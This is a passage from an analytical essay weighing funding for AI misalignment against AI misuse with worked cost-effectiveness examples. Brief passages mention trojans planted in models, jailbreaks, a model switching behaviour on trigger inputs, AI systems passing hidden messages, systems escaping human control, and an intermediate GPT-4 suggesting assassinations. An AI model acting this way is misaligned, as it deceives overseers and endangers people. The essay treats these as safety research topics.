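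A square-root curve is steepest at the beginning, so it has no early period in which extra work becomes more valuable. This counts against the idea that new fields have rising returns. But Cotton-Barratt doubted that the number of first-rate contributors was a good measure of progress, and a field has to produce some before anyone can count them.

Coefficient Giving's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) covers fields such as bioethics, geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy, as well as disappointments such as cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology. Advocates of cryonics and nanotechnology courted the public before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighbouring disciplines. The resulting hostility plausibly stunted both fields. If so, some early work had negative returns, which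 a logarithmic curve does not allow.

### When early returns rise

The main objection to favouring small fields is that the first people in them do a different kind of work from those who come later. They write down the problems, train students, start journals and persuade someone to offer jobs, all of which make later researchers more productive. The post *Against neglectedness* makes the related complaint that diminishing returns are a hypothesis about how people work on a problem and should not be built into the definitions.

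saulius, in *A cause can be too neglected*, had thought it an advantage that seemingly nobody was working on baitfish, fish stocking or the rodents that people feed to pet snakes. He came to see it as a disadvantage as well, because a new cause has set-up costs. The first is learning about a subject on which there is little earlier work to build on.

An S-shaped curve describes this situation. Let x be the total spending on a problem, measured so that x = 1 is the point at which half of it is solved, and suppose that

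share solved = x² ÷ (1 + x²).

The value of a little more spending is the slope of this curve, 2x ÷ (1 + x²)². The last column below shows what an analyst would expect if she assumed logarithmic returns and chose the constant so that her estimate is correct at x = 0.5.

| Spending so far (x) | Share solved | Actual marginal value | Marginal value under logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.20 | 3.20 |
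| 0.5 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.16 |

If the four problems are equal in size, extra spending does the most good on the one at x = 0.5, even though the one at x = 0.1 has received a fifth as much. The slope peaks at about x = 0.58, when a quarter of the problem is solved. The logarithmic rule is exactly right at x = 0.5 and x = 2, so an analyst who checked only those points would miss that it overstates the value of extra spending sixteenfold at x = 0.1. Extending historical data from established fields to a field with a few dozen people risks the same error.

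The three-factor formula still gives the right answer in this example if the analyst estimates tractability separately at x = 0.1, where it is very low.

Rising returns can continue in fields that look crowded. Donny Feng gives solar power as an example. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy in the first half of 2025, most of it into solar, yet solar panels generate only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng argues that extra investment still amplifies other investment by building up the surrounding industries. That may be true, but the experience curve lowers returns, because each further cut in the cost of panels requires another doubling of total production, which is already enormous.

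### Credit for the money that follows

Early work may also attract later funding. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* suggested that this could restore something like logarithmic returns in expectation. Suppose a problem in the S-shaped example stands at x = 0.1 and will eventually reach 0.5. The value of one more early unit, and so whether the suggestion holds, depends on why spending rises.

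| What happens later | Value of one more unit at x = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Spending stays at 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Others raise it to 0.5 whatever the early funder does | 0.64 |
| Each early unit attracts four more | 3.20 |

The last figure exactly matches what logarithmic returns predict because, if later spending is always proportional to early spending, a 1% increase at the start becomes a 1% increase at the end. The reply to the objection is therefore sound when that proportionality holds. If later funders would have come anyway, as governments were bound to do with COVID-19 vaccines, the early funder gets credit only for adding one more unit to a larger total.

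Even the 3.20 is a gross figure, because it leaves out what the four later units would have done elsewhere. If each would have done 0.64 on some other problem, that problem loses 2.56, and the early funder's net credit is 0.64. She earns the full credit only if the money she attracts would otherwise have done almost nothing.

Deliberate field-building can work, but there is much less historical evidence about the size of this multiplier. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser concluded that people have tried most of the obvious methods, such as funding workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often succeed. He also considered how far outside events, such as changes in geopolitics, contributed to a field's growth. One famous example is the Rockefeller Foundation's support for molecular biology. By one count, 15 of the 18 Nobel Prizes awarded in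 the field by 1965 went to people the foundation had funded, on average about two decades earlier. Nobody knows how many of them would have done the work without its money, and the example is famous because it succeeded.

### Attempts to measure field-building in AI safety

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, commissioned the most detailed attempt to quantify field-building in AI safety, a set of cost-effectiveness models of its own and others' programmes. The unit was the quality-adjusted research year, defined as 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to make them fail).

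The modellers counted a professor as ten scientists, and a doctoral student or an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. They gave research on trojans, hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model, ten times the weight of research on adversarial robustness. For each programme, they estimated how many people it would reach, how far it would change their careers or topics, and how many would stay in AI. The benefit was the research years expected with the programme minus those expected without it.

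| Programme | Cost | Adjusted research years | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
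| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| For comparison: paying a scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| For comparison: paying a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social event looks 170 times as cost-effective as hiring a scientist. At about $15 a head, it would have had some 350 guests, which works out to around 0.4 adjusted research years per guest in the model. Many guests were professors, who count tenfold, and the modellers assumed that each guest's research would shift very slightly towards safety for years afterwards. Most of the result comes from multiplying that tiny shift by many people and many years. The modellers said they had filled in most of their assumptions second-hand after brief thought, and they offered the figures as a starting point for discussion. A social event also cannot absorb much more money.

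These models use a discount rate to represent the case for early work. The modellers valued research a year from now at 20% less than research today, because young subfields often grow exponentially and early researchers influence their direction. They thought that if research on the inner workings of neural networks had begun a year earlier, the subfield might have had 20% more researchers. At that rate, a research year eight years from now, about when a third-year undergraduate would finish a doctorate, is worth a sixth of one today. Someone who thinks research will become 20% more valuable each year, because it can use more advanced AI systems, would value that later research year at 4.3 research years today. The two values differ by a factor of about 26, enough to reverse the choice between training students and influencing professionals.

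The models also measure only the supply of research labour. They could show that a workshop cheaply moves a field to the right along the S-shaped curve, but they don't estimate the curve's slope there. They leave out work by politicians and lobbyists, which matters more for misuse because much of the remedy is law and enforcement. The relevance weights also partly determine the choice between the two risks before any calculation. A hypothetical prize for making AI systems averse to power, a misalignment topic, got 100 times the weight of adversarial robustness, which helps to stop users from getting a model to bypass its safeguards.

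More recent evidence is thinner and mostly informal. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, an EA Forum discussion from September 2025, participants gave reasons why AI safety has no equivalent of GiveWell, the charity evaluator. A participant from Longview Philanthropy said that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises people who give more than $100,000 a year. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* gave figures implying that one more place at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, costs $20,000 to $25,000. The same commenter thought that even very capable people in the field might differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more. If that is even roughly right, the average cost of a trainee is a poor guide to the value of training.

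Holton, another commenter on the forum, objected to ranking training programmes by cost per researcher because people often go from one programme to the next, so the programmes complement each other. He thought a shortage of people who can define and lead a research project limits the field, while competent software engineers are arriving in large numbers. On that view, extra engineers have sharply diminishing returns and extra research leaders have high ones, a difference that total headcount would not show.

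### Where the two risks stand

Nobody can confidently place misalignment or misuse on the curve, because x depends on how much work would solve half the problem. But technical research on misalignment seems to have left the flat stretch at the beginning. The programmes in the 2023 models covered AI safety generally, but newcomers to alignment can use their courses, stipends and workshops. If Holton is right, the field already has more willing workers than leaders, which is a problem for a field that is already growing.

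Misuse covers several fields. Work against fraud, hacking and epidemics has had employers, journals and legal powers for decades, and people studying how AI changes these threats can draw on them. Little of the set-up work that worried saulius is therefore needed, even where few people work on the AI part. Power concentration is probably the least developed field. Researchers can borrow ideas from political science and constitutional law, but they have fewer agreed research problems and career paths.

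If effort on misalignment is at 0.5 and effort on conventional misuse is at 2, misuse has had four times the effort and the next unit there achieves a quarter as much, as it would under the logarithmic rule. If misalignment is at 0.1 instead, misuse has had twenty times the effort, but the next unit achieves only about 1.2 times as much on misalignment as on misuse. Similarly, if power concentration is at 0.1 and misalignment is at 0.5, the next unit could achieve less on power concentration even though it is more neglected. A researcher drawn to power concentration for its neglectedness should ask who would join her, because much of the value of being early depends on that.

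## The argument for misalignment before misuse, with numbers

Many people in AI safety think that society can handle most misuse by extending the methods it already uses against terrorists and hackers, while researchers have worked on misalignment for years and still do not know how to solve it. Put that way, the view does not yet favour misalignment, because a problem that has resisted years of work is probably less tractable. The difficulty helps the argument only if other people will not do the work. Written out, the argument has four premises:

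1. Governments, police forces and companies already have strong reasons of their own to stop people from misusing AI.
2. Few employers pay anyone to prevent misalignment.
3. Returns to effort diminish, so the next researcher or dollar achieves more where there has been less effort so far.
4. The people making the choice have skills that suit alignment research.

If all four hold, these people should work on misalignment, unless misuse is so much larger or more tractable that it makes up for being more crowded.

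### Who already has a reason to act

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) supports the first premise. It notes that humans have "mature institutions for preventing the infliction of severe harms upon society", such as law, police forces and intelligence services. It adds that these institutions take time to adapt and that AI is changing quickly enough to disrupt them. This is a reason to expect more misuse, but governments will still want to stop it.

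Governments have less reason to prevent misuse of AI when they are the ones misusing it. *AI regulation is unsafe*, a forum post, argues that governments will want AI for predictive policing and propaganda, and that their military ambitions will preserve the most dangerous kinds of misuse. It cites the precedent of nuclear technology, where governments cracked down on civilian use while racing one another to build weapons. Another post, *Aligning the aligners*, claims that ensuring an obedient, superhuman AI system serves everyone is even more neglected than AI governance in general. The first premise is therefore much more likely to hold for crimes by private individuals than for abuses by states, and treating the two as separate problems changes the answer.

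For the second premise, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for machine-learning researchers, lists features that make a problem likely to be neglected. Most researchers may lack the skills for it, the benefits of solving it may be spread too widely for anyone to profit, it may concern the far future, or people may not think it "respectable or serious". Misalignment had all of these features to some degree in 2022, though respectability, at least, can change within a few years.

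### An invented example

Suppose that misalignment and misuse have the following figures, all of them invented. Real spending is a separate and difficult question.

| | Misalignment | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving the whole problem | 10 units | 4 units |
| Share solved by doubling the effort | 5% | 10% |
| Current spending | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Good done by another $1 million | 0.0025 units | 0.0002 units |

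The last row is the product of the three factors. Another million dollars solves 0.025% of misalignment but only 0.005% of misuse. With scale included, the product for misalignment is 12.5 times the product for misuse.

Misalignment's larger scale gives it a lead of 2.5 to 1 over misuse, which its lower tractability cuts to 1.25 to 1. Neglectedness multiplies that by ten. The resulting lead of 12.5 to 1 is still a close call on 80,000 Hours' scale, but fairly large errors would not reverse it. Someone who thinks misuse is twice as large and four times as tractable as the table assumes would still favour misalignment, by about 1.6 to 1.

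The fourth premise adds a multiplier for how productive a particular person would be on each problem. An expert on disease surveillance who would achieve twenty times as much against misuse as against misalignment should choose misuse, despite the factor of 12.5 in favour of misalignment. A machine-learning researcher might lean the other way, but by less than the premise suggests, because making a model resist "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round its safeguards) mainly prevents misuse and requires much the same skills as alignment research. A donor's money can go to either problem, so her multiplier depends on which projects she can judge well.

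### If returns diminish more slowly

The factor of ten for neglectedness assumes logarithmic returns, but the value of an extra dollar could fall more slowly than that as spending grows. Suppose the analyst's 5% and 10% both describe what would happen if spending on the problem rose from $200 million to $400 million. She would then have to estimate what an extra dollar achieves against misuse, where spending is already $2 billion.

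| As spending rises, the value of the next dollar falls | Lead of misalignment | Share of misuse solved by going from $200 million to $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| in proportion to spending (logarithmic returns) | 12.5 to 1 | 33% |
| with the square root of spending | about 4 to 1 | 52% |
| not at all | 1.25 to 1 | 90% |

The last column helps check the assumption about returns. Anyone who thinks returns have not diminished must also think that the last $1.8 billion solved nine-tenths of the misuse problem. If misuse is far from solved, either the bottom row is wrong or the 10% was too high.

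The table does not apply if the 10% describes a doubling from today's $2 billion. The estimate then already reflects any diminishing returns so far, and the lead is 12.5 to 1 under all three rules. An analyst therefore has to know which doubling her experts had in mind. If she applies an estimate from the early days of work on misuse to today's spending, she is assuming logarithmic returns.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give another reason to question the third premise. They measure safety in "nines of reliability", where 99% reliability is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine cuts the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe tenfold. If that chance is the same every year, civilisation then lasts ten times as long on average. They conclude that the returns to work on adding nines do not diminish steeply.

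This is right if there is only one danger. Suppose instead that misalignment and misuse each have a 1% chance of ending civilisation every year, which gives it an expected lifespan of about 50 years. Cutting the risk from misalignment tenfold raises this to about 91 years, a gain of 41. A second tenfold cut adds only about 8 more, because nearly all the remaining risk then comes from misuse. Further work on misalignment becomes valuable again only if somebody also reduces misuse.

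### Dividing the whole budget

The 12.5 applies to the next dollar. A planner who controlled all the money spent on both problems would face a different calculation. With logarithmic returns, another million dollars is worth 0.5 divided by current spending on misalignment, in millions, or 0.4 divided by current spending on misuse. (The 0.5 and 0.4 are scale times tractability.) The planner should shift money towards the better option until the two are equal:

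0.5 ÷ misalignment spending = 0.4 ÷ misuse spending.

Misalignment then gets 56% of spending and misuse 44%, a ratio of 5 to 4. Neglectedness drops out because the planner decides how neglected each problem is. Of the $2.2 billion in the example, about $1.2 billion would go to misalignment and $1 billion to misuse. If spending on misuse stayed at $2 billion, new money should go to misalignment until it had $2.5 billion. Misalignment's lead would shrink as its funding grew, and would be 2.5 to 1 when it had $1 billion.

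If everyone took the figure of 12.5 as a reason to abandon misuse, far too much money would move to misalignment. Once only $100 million was left for misuse, the next dollar would do about 17 times as much good there as on misalignment.

When returns diminish more slowly, misalignment's lead is smaller but the ideal split is more lopsided. Under the square-root rule, where the lead is about 4, the planner should give misalignment 61%. If returns do not diminish at all, the lead is only 1.25 but never shrinks, so misalignment should get everything until it is solved.

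Hendrycks and Mazeika warned about this confusion between the margin and the whole. They argued that the framework can help an individual researcher but is "not a suitable guide for entire research communities, influential research intellectuals, or grantmakers". If a whole community left the popular problems, those problems would become neglected.

For grantmakers the warning seems too strong, since the 56% comes from the same framework. The right approach depends on how much money they move. A foundation with $20 million to give would reduce the lead only from 12.5 to about 11.4, so it can treat itself as a marginal donor. A government with $3 billion would have to aim for the best split, which in the example is about $2.7 billion for misalignment and $0.3 billion for misuse. A well-known researcher whose advice a thousand people follow is in much the same position as the government, although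 she may think she is giving career advice to one person at a time.

They also warn that people put too much weight on neglectedness, because it is often the easiest factor to estimate. Researchers often dismiss a problem just because other groups are interested in it, when they should look at the product of all three factors. Suppose a third problem gets only $20 million, solving it would be worth 0.5 units, and doubling the effort would solve 1% of it. It is ten times as neglected as misalignment, but another million dollars spent on it does only a tenth as much good. A researcher who ruled out every problem with more than $100 million in funding would still choose the third problem.

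### Companies that sell aligned products

The second premise leaves out the alignment work that companies do to please their customers. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, a paper for governments and foundations that fund alignment, point out that the same techniques often make a system both safer and more useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. It can make a model better at summarising text and more likely to refuse harmful requests. A foundation that funds such work may add little, because a company might have done it anyway.

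Guest and colleagues reply that they expect companies to neglect the alignment work that reduces large-scale risk, for three reasons. Competition may make it rational for each company to spend its money on keeping up with rivals. Companies can also observe gains in usefulness more easily than reductions in catastrophic risk. Finally, they may capture much of the value of their systems while other people bear most of the damage from a disaster, although Guest and colleagues did not try to measure the extent of this. They advise public funders to support the work with the highest ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness, such as training systems not to seek more power than they need and deliberately creating misaligned models in the laboratory to study them.

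After this reply, the argument supports spending on only a few kinds of alignment research, and an analyst who adopts it must estimate the scale and tractability of those kinds alone. The second reason also implies lower tractability. If progress on reducing catastrophic risk is hard to measure, that keeps companies away, but it also makes progress harder for researchers.

Suppose that companies in the invented example also spend $800 million on aligning their products for commercial reasons, and that a quarter of this is as useful against catastrophic misalignment as the original $200 million. Effective spending is then $400 million and the lead falls to 6.25. If all of the companies' spending is equally useful, the lead falls to 2.5. If half of each grant also replaces money that companies would have spent, the lead halves in both cases.

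The analyst would have to make the same adjustment for misuse, because companies also try to prevent it. They do so because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention, misuse can bring bad publicity, stricter regulation and liability for damages.

### Which danger comes first

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a forum post, argues that misuse should take priority because it happens earlier. People can already do harm with systems such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, and each more powerful model will let them do more. Humanity therefore must solve deliberate harm first to have a good chance of reaching the misalignment problem.

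Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe from misuse and, if humanity survives that, a 15% chance of one from misalignment. The chance of avoiding both is 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%. Cutting misuse risk by one percentage point raises that chance by 0.85 points, and cutting misalignment risk by one point raises it by 0.80 points. The order of the two risks therefore makes almost no difference to the value of reducing each one, unless the earlier catastrophe is very likely. Most early misuse would also fall far short of ending civilisation, so people would still have to deal with misalignment later.

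Timing matters more for deciding when to spend the money. If misuse is most dangerous in two years and misalignment in ten, a donor could fund work on misuse now and alignment later. She would lose little if late alignment work is as good as early work, but Hendrycks and Mazeika give reasons to doubt that it is. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which drew on several technologies and estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. They also note that the early internet's designers left security out of many protocols, which still causes problems today. Neither example is about AI, but both suggest that putting off alignment work could make it less effective.

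The post also claims that solving deliberate harm first would make alignment much easier, although its author concedes that more powerful systems might subvert the same methods. Whether it would help depends on the method. Training a model to refuse harmful actions no matter who asks probably contributes to alignment, but checking customers' identities and turning away suspicious ones prevents misuse without changing the model.

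### When alignment helps the wrong people

The calculation so far leaves out Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's point that alignment can increase the risk of misuse. They think catastrophic misuse of highly capable AI probably requires a system fairly well aligned with somebody, because a dictator cannot carry out a long plan with a system that pursues its own aims.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look at how this could happen with particular techniques. In representation engineering, researchers alter the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The same procedure can make a model less honest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can train a model towards almost any set of preferences, and a small amount of further training can undo what a developer has instilled. The danger also depends on access. Anyone who can use a model can try a jailbreak, but retraining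 it requires more access, and changing its internal patterns normally requires the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can do all three. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and note that they considered only a few techniques.

Guest and colleagues distinguish cases by whom the system obeys. If a company aligns a chatbot with its own intentions and a customer wants help with a bioweapon, better alignment makes a refusal more likely, but if the company or government that controls the system is malicious, better alignment makes the misuse easier. Even a well-meaning developer can produce a harmful model partway through training. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be helpful and only later to be harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the intermediate version suggested assassinating leaders in the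 field and named them. There is no suggestion that OpenAI meant to release that version.

In the extreme case, catastrophic misuse is possible only with aligned systems. Solving misalignment in the invented example then prevents a loss of 10 units but exposes the world to a loss of 4, so its scale falls to 6 and the lead falls from 12.5 to 7.5. But work on misuse also loses value, because it matters only if someone solves misalignment. If there is a 50% chance of that, the scale of misuse falls from 4 to 2 and the lead rises to 15. The trade-off weakens the case for working on misalignment if the chance is above 60% and strengthens it if the chance is lower.

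Partial alignment is more worrying. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a possible worst case in which systems are controllable enough to be misused but still likely to escape human control. Guest and colleagues describe a related "dangerous valley". Suppose a company would gain $10 billion by releasing a system and lose $100 billion in a catastrophe, while society would gain $50 billion or lose $10 trillion. The company will release the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society benefits only if it is below 0.5%. Alignment work that reduces the chance from 20% to 5% leads the company to release a system it would otherwise have withheld, with an expected loss to society of $450 billion. In this range, alignment work does harm unless it reduces the chance below 0.5% or a regulator can block the release.

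None of these writers wants alignment research to stop. *Position* (2026), which warns that alignment methods can serve censors, explicitly rejects stopping it, because poorly aligned chatbots have already harmed people and misalignment becomes more dangerous as systems act with less supervision. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look for work that reduces one danger without increasing the other. One candidate is robustness research, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it. Another is to align systems with the interests of everyone they affect, although in practice someone may retrain them.

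They put more hope in social measures, such as slowing races between developers, having outsiders assess risks before release, and clarifying who is liable for damage. These measures plausibly reduce both dangers, so a donor who funds them can worry less about the trade-off. The measures also need lawyers and policy specialists more than machine-learning researchers, so on the fourth premise most alignment researchers would be the wrong people to work on them.

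## How the answer depends on where each problem's boundary lies

Misalignment's lead of 12.5 to 1 in the invented example depends on what counts as misalignment and misuse. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones. For instance, combating malaria looks more pressing than improving global health because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. Both scores can be right, but comparing a narrow problem with a broad one can mislead. A motivated person could also make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently.

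### Redrawing the invented example

Misuse received $2 billion in the example because the total covered everyone who tries to stop people from doing harm with AI. An analyst could instead count only the safeguards that developers build into their own systems, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Perfect safeguards would not stop someone who uses a different model, so suppose that solving this smaller problem is worth 2 units of good instead of 4. Suppose also that developers spend $100 million on it and doubling the effort would still solve 10%. Another million dollars then does 2 × 10% ÷ 100 = 0.002 units of good, and misalignment's lead falls to a factor of 1.25.

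She could also define misalignment more broadly. The $200 million covered research on dangerous misalignment. If she adds all the work that companies do to make their models follow instructions, the total might be $4 billion. Another $1 million then yields 10 × 5% ÷ 4,000 = 0.000125 units, and misuse in its original, broad sense leads by a factor of 1.6.

| What counts | Good done by another $1 million on misalignment | Good done by another $1 million on misuse | Leader |
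|---|---|---|---|
| Original definitions | 0.0025 | 0.0002 | Misalignment, 12.5 to 1 |
| Misuse is developers' safeguards only | 0.0025 | 0.002 | Misalignment, 1.25 to 1 |
| Misalignment includes all instruction-following work | 0.000125 | 0.0002 | Misuse, 1.6 to 1 |
| Both changes | 0.000125 | 0.002 | Misuse, 16 to 1 |

The comparison changes by a factor of 200 between the top row and the bottom one, even though spending and knowledge about AI are the same in both. That is 4.6 points on the scale that 80,000 Hours uses, and its staff become reasonably confident about a ranking when the difference is four points.

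### What the score of a broad problem measures

Suppose someone merges two problems. One has scale S₁, tractability T₁ and spending R₁, and the other has S₂, T₂ and R₂. Doubling the money for both does S₁T₁ + S₂T₂ units of good and costs R₁ + R₂, so the value of another dollar is

(S₁T₁ + S₂T₂) ÷ (R₁ + R₂).

The score of a broad problem that combines the two is the average of their separate values, weighted by their shares of current spending. It is therefore the value of a dollar spread across the whole area in the same proportions as today's money.

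In the third row of the table, 5% of the $4 billion pays for research that does 0.0025 units of good per million dollars. Keeping tractability at 5% means assuming that the other 95% of the spending does nothing about dangerous misalignment, so the average is 0.000125. That may be a fair estimate for a dollar spread across the whole industry, but a foundation would give its dollar to a research group, where it does as much good as before.

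Spending is twenty times higher under the broad definition, so tractability would have to rise from 5% to 100% for the foundation's dollar to be worth as much as before. That is the highest possible entry on the scoring table 80,000 Hours uses. Misalignment would stay narrowly in first place with a tractability of just over 8%.

An analyst is unlikely to arrive at 100% by asking experts what a doubling would achieve. Even if all of the extra $4 billion went to the original kind of research, that research would have 21 times its present budget, or about 4.4 doublings. At 5% each, these would solve 22% of the problem, and misalignment would lead by about 2.7 to 1. The lead shrinks because doubling the broad total multiplies the small field's budget many times over, and returns diminish along the way. She would do better to ask about a 1% increase in the broad total. The extra $40 million would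 solve about 1.3% of the problem if it all went to that research, and if she asks the same question about misuse, the lead returns to between 11 and 12 to 1.

The averaging rule is also a check on the narrow definition of misuse. If safeguards get $100 million and return 0.002 units per million, the other $1.9 billion must return only about 0.0001 units per million for the average to be 0.0002. Anyone who accepts both scores therefore believes that money for safeguards does 19 times as much good as the rest of the money spent against misuse. She may be right, but then she has found the best part of misuse and should compare it with the best part of misalignment. If that is research in which people deliberately create misaligned models to study them, with a scale of 3 units, a tractability of 5% and spending of $20 million, another million dollars does 0.0075 units of good there, 3.75 times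 as much as on safeguards.

### When the factors describe different problems

Each row of the table uses one definition of each problem. Switching definitions partway through is a worse mistake, because the three fractions cancel only if scale and tractability refer to the same problem, and tractability and neglectedness refer to the same pool of resources. For this reason 80,000 Hours recommends assessing scale and neglectedness "as a pair".

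Suppose two analysts agree on every fact but measure misuse differently. One takes its scale in the broad sense (4 units) but counts only the $100 million that developers spend on safeguards. Another million dollars spent on misuse then seems to do 0.004 units of good, 1.6 times as much as it would do for misalignment. The other analyst takes the narrow scale (2 units) and the broad spending ($2 billion) and gets 0.0001 units, which is a fortieth of the first estimate and a twenty-fifth of the figure for misalignment.

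A mismatch in tractability is harder to notice. An expert on safeguards might say, correctly, that another $100 million would solve 10% of the problem she works on. If that problem is half of misuse, the money would solve only 5% of misuse, so an analyst who multiplies her 10% by the scale of all misuse overestimates the value of the work by a factor of two.

Effective altruists often make the same slip when they say that companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI while hardly anyone works on AI safety. "AI safety" sounds like everything that would make AI safe, but they usually count only technical researchers who worry about catastrophes, and leave out work on reliability, regulation and public opinion. Technical safety research may well be neglected, but that small count should be weighed only against the part of the danger that such research can remove.

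### Two kinds of misuse

Some people in AI safety think "misuse" covers two problems. One is that people with little power may gain the ability to do great harm. For example, terrorists might use AI to design a biological weapon. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo seriously tried to make such weapons and failed, and AI could supply the skill that a group like this lacks. The danger is great only where AI helps attackers much more than it helps defenders. The other problem is that a head of government or the head of an AI company may use AI to concentrate power.

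Stopping terrorists and stopping a chief executive who wants to seize power require different remedies. Against terrorists, a company can train its model to refuse to help them, make the refusals hard to bypass and remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. A chief executive can order his staff to switch off the refusals. Computer security stops outsiders from stealing the model, but he already has full authority to use it. Transparency would help more, since a small conspiracy is less likely to succeed if many people know what the company's systems can do.

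Refusals may still have some value against such a chief executive. He would need a version of the model without safeguards to get help with a coup, and the company could restrict access to that version. The restriction would be practical only if the ordinary version were safe enough for everyone's daily work. Restricting access would not hinder a government that uses AI to do more of what it already does, such as watching dissidents.

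Suppose that, in the invented example, each kind of misuse is worth 2 units. Work against weak actors gets $1.95 billion, and doubling it would solve 15% of that problem. Work against power concentration gets $50 million, and doubling it would solve 5%. Together the two doublings do 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 units of good, the same as when misuse was one problem. Another million dollars does about 0.00015 units of good against weak actors and 0.002 against power concentration. Spent on misalignment, it would do about 16 times as much good as against weak actors, but only 1.25 times as much as against power concentration. The original ratio of 12.5 was close to the figure for weak actors because work against them gets 97.5% of the misuse money.

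Some definitions exclude part of power concentration altogether. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent. This leaves out a chief executive who sets his company's intentions and uses its system for a coup. The coup is not misalignment, because the system obeys him, or a mistake, because the system does not cause the harm inadvertently. The paper's remaining area, structural risks, covers harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour. The coup does not fit there either, because changing the chief executive's behaviour would have prevented it. The paper says that its areas are not exhaustive and that they group risks with similar remedies. An analyst who used them as a list of problems to score would leave this danger out.

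### Training that belongs to both problems, or neither

Developers spend heavily on training models with human feedback, and people disagree about whether this is alignment research or product development. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung start from a rough definition of alignment that covers any attempt to make a system do what its designers or users want, so training a chatbot to give more useful answers counts. Someone concerned about systems that seize power might count very little of this training as alignment work.

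Researchers at Google DeepMind list later rounds of training among the remedies for misuse, because developers can use them to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Their plan against misalignment also depends on using better oversight to train the model. A single training run could therefore count as spending on misuse, misalignment, both or neither.

Analysts do not need to settle the disagreement over the definition if they are sure that a commercial dollar achieves well under 60% of what a research dollar achieves against dangerous misalignment. Of the $4 billion in the third row of the table, $3.8 billion is commercial. Suppose that each commercial dollar is worth a fixed fraction of a research dollar, and that doubling the useful total solves 5% of the problem. Misuse then overtakes misalignment only when useful spending passes $2.5 billion, which requires the fraction to be at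 least 60%. If the fraction is 10%, misalignment still leads by 4.3 to 1.

### Harm that needs both a person and a machine

Other cases are hard to classify even with perfect information. In *Misalignment and misuse*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2020) imagines Bob, whose struggling business will thrive if he buys an AI system to plan its strategy. Such systems also accumulate resources and influence, and their only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. Bob suspects that they will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as business owners run petrol vehicles while believing that climate change will eventually be a disaster. In the end the systems use all the resources in the universe to keep twenty-first-century businesses going.

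The systems' strange values won, which suggests misalignment. But Bob knowingly preferred this outcome to a long and glorious human future in which he did not succeed, which suggests misuse. The legislators and manufacturers who left the decision to Bob may simply have made a mistake. Grace argues that the disaster required both Bob's choice and the systems' aims, and that nobody should dismiss it as an odd corner case because it is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

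A harm with two necessary causes counts toward the scale of both problems. The harm in Bob's case would not have happened if people had built systems with better aims or had stopped him from buying his. An analyst comparing the next dollar spent on misalignment with the next dollar spent on misuse can therefore count the same harm under each. She should not add the two scales to get the total danger, because that would count the harm twice. She should also give the harm less weight under misalignment if others are likely to solve the misuse half. It is harder to decide which budget should cover Bob's case, because it calls for rules about what a law-abiding firm may buy, and neither alignment researchers nor counter-terrorism police work on those.

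In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk about research he had done at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) went further and proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment, though he called the talk a provocation. People now use AI systems as tools, but he argued that once the systems act as agents, misusing one will mean telling it to do something harmful by itself. After that it will behave much like a misaligned system, and the two cases will differ only in how they began.

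He thought that technical work on the two problems overlaps more than people assume:

- Monitoring AI systems for bad behaviour needs much of the same infrastructure as monitoring users.
- Some researchers fear that a system will behave well for a time and then switch to a different policy. Finding such a system resembles finding a trojan, or backdoor, because in both cases certain inputs set off the change.
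- One AI system might pass another a hidden message that makes it do something bad. A human who writes a jailbreak does the same thing.

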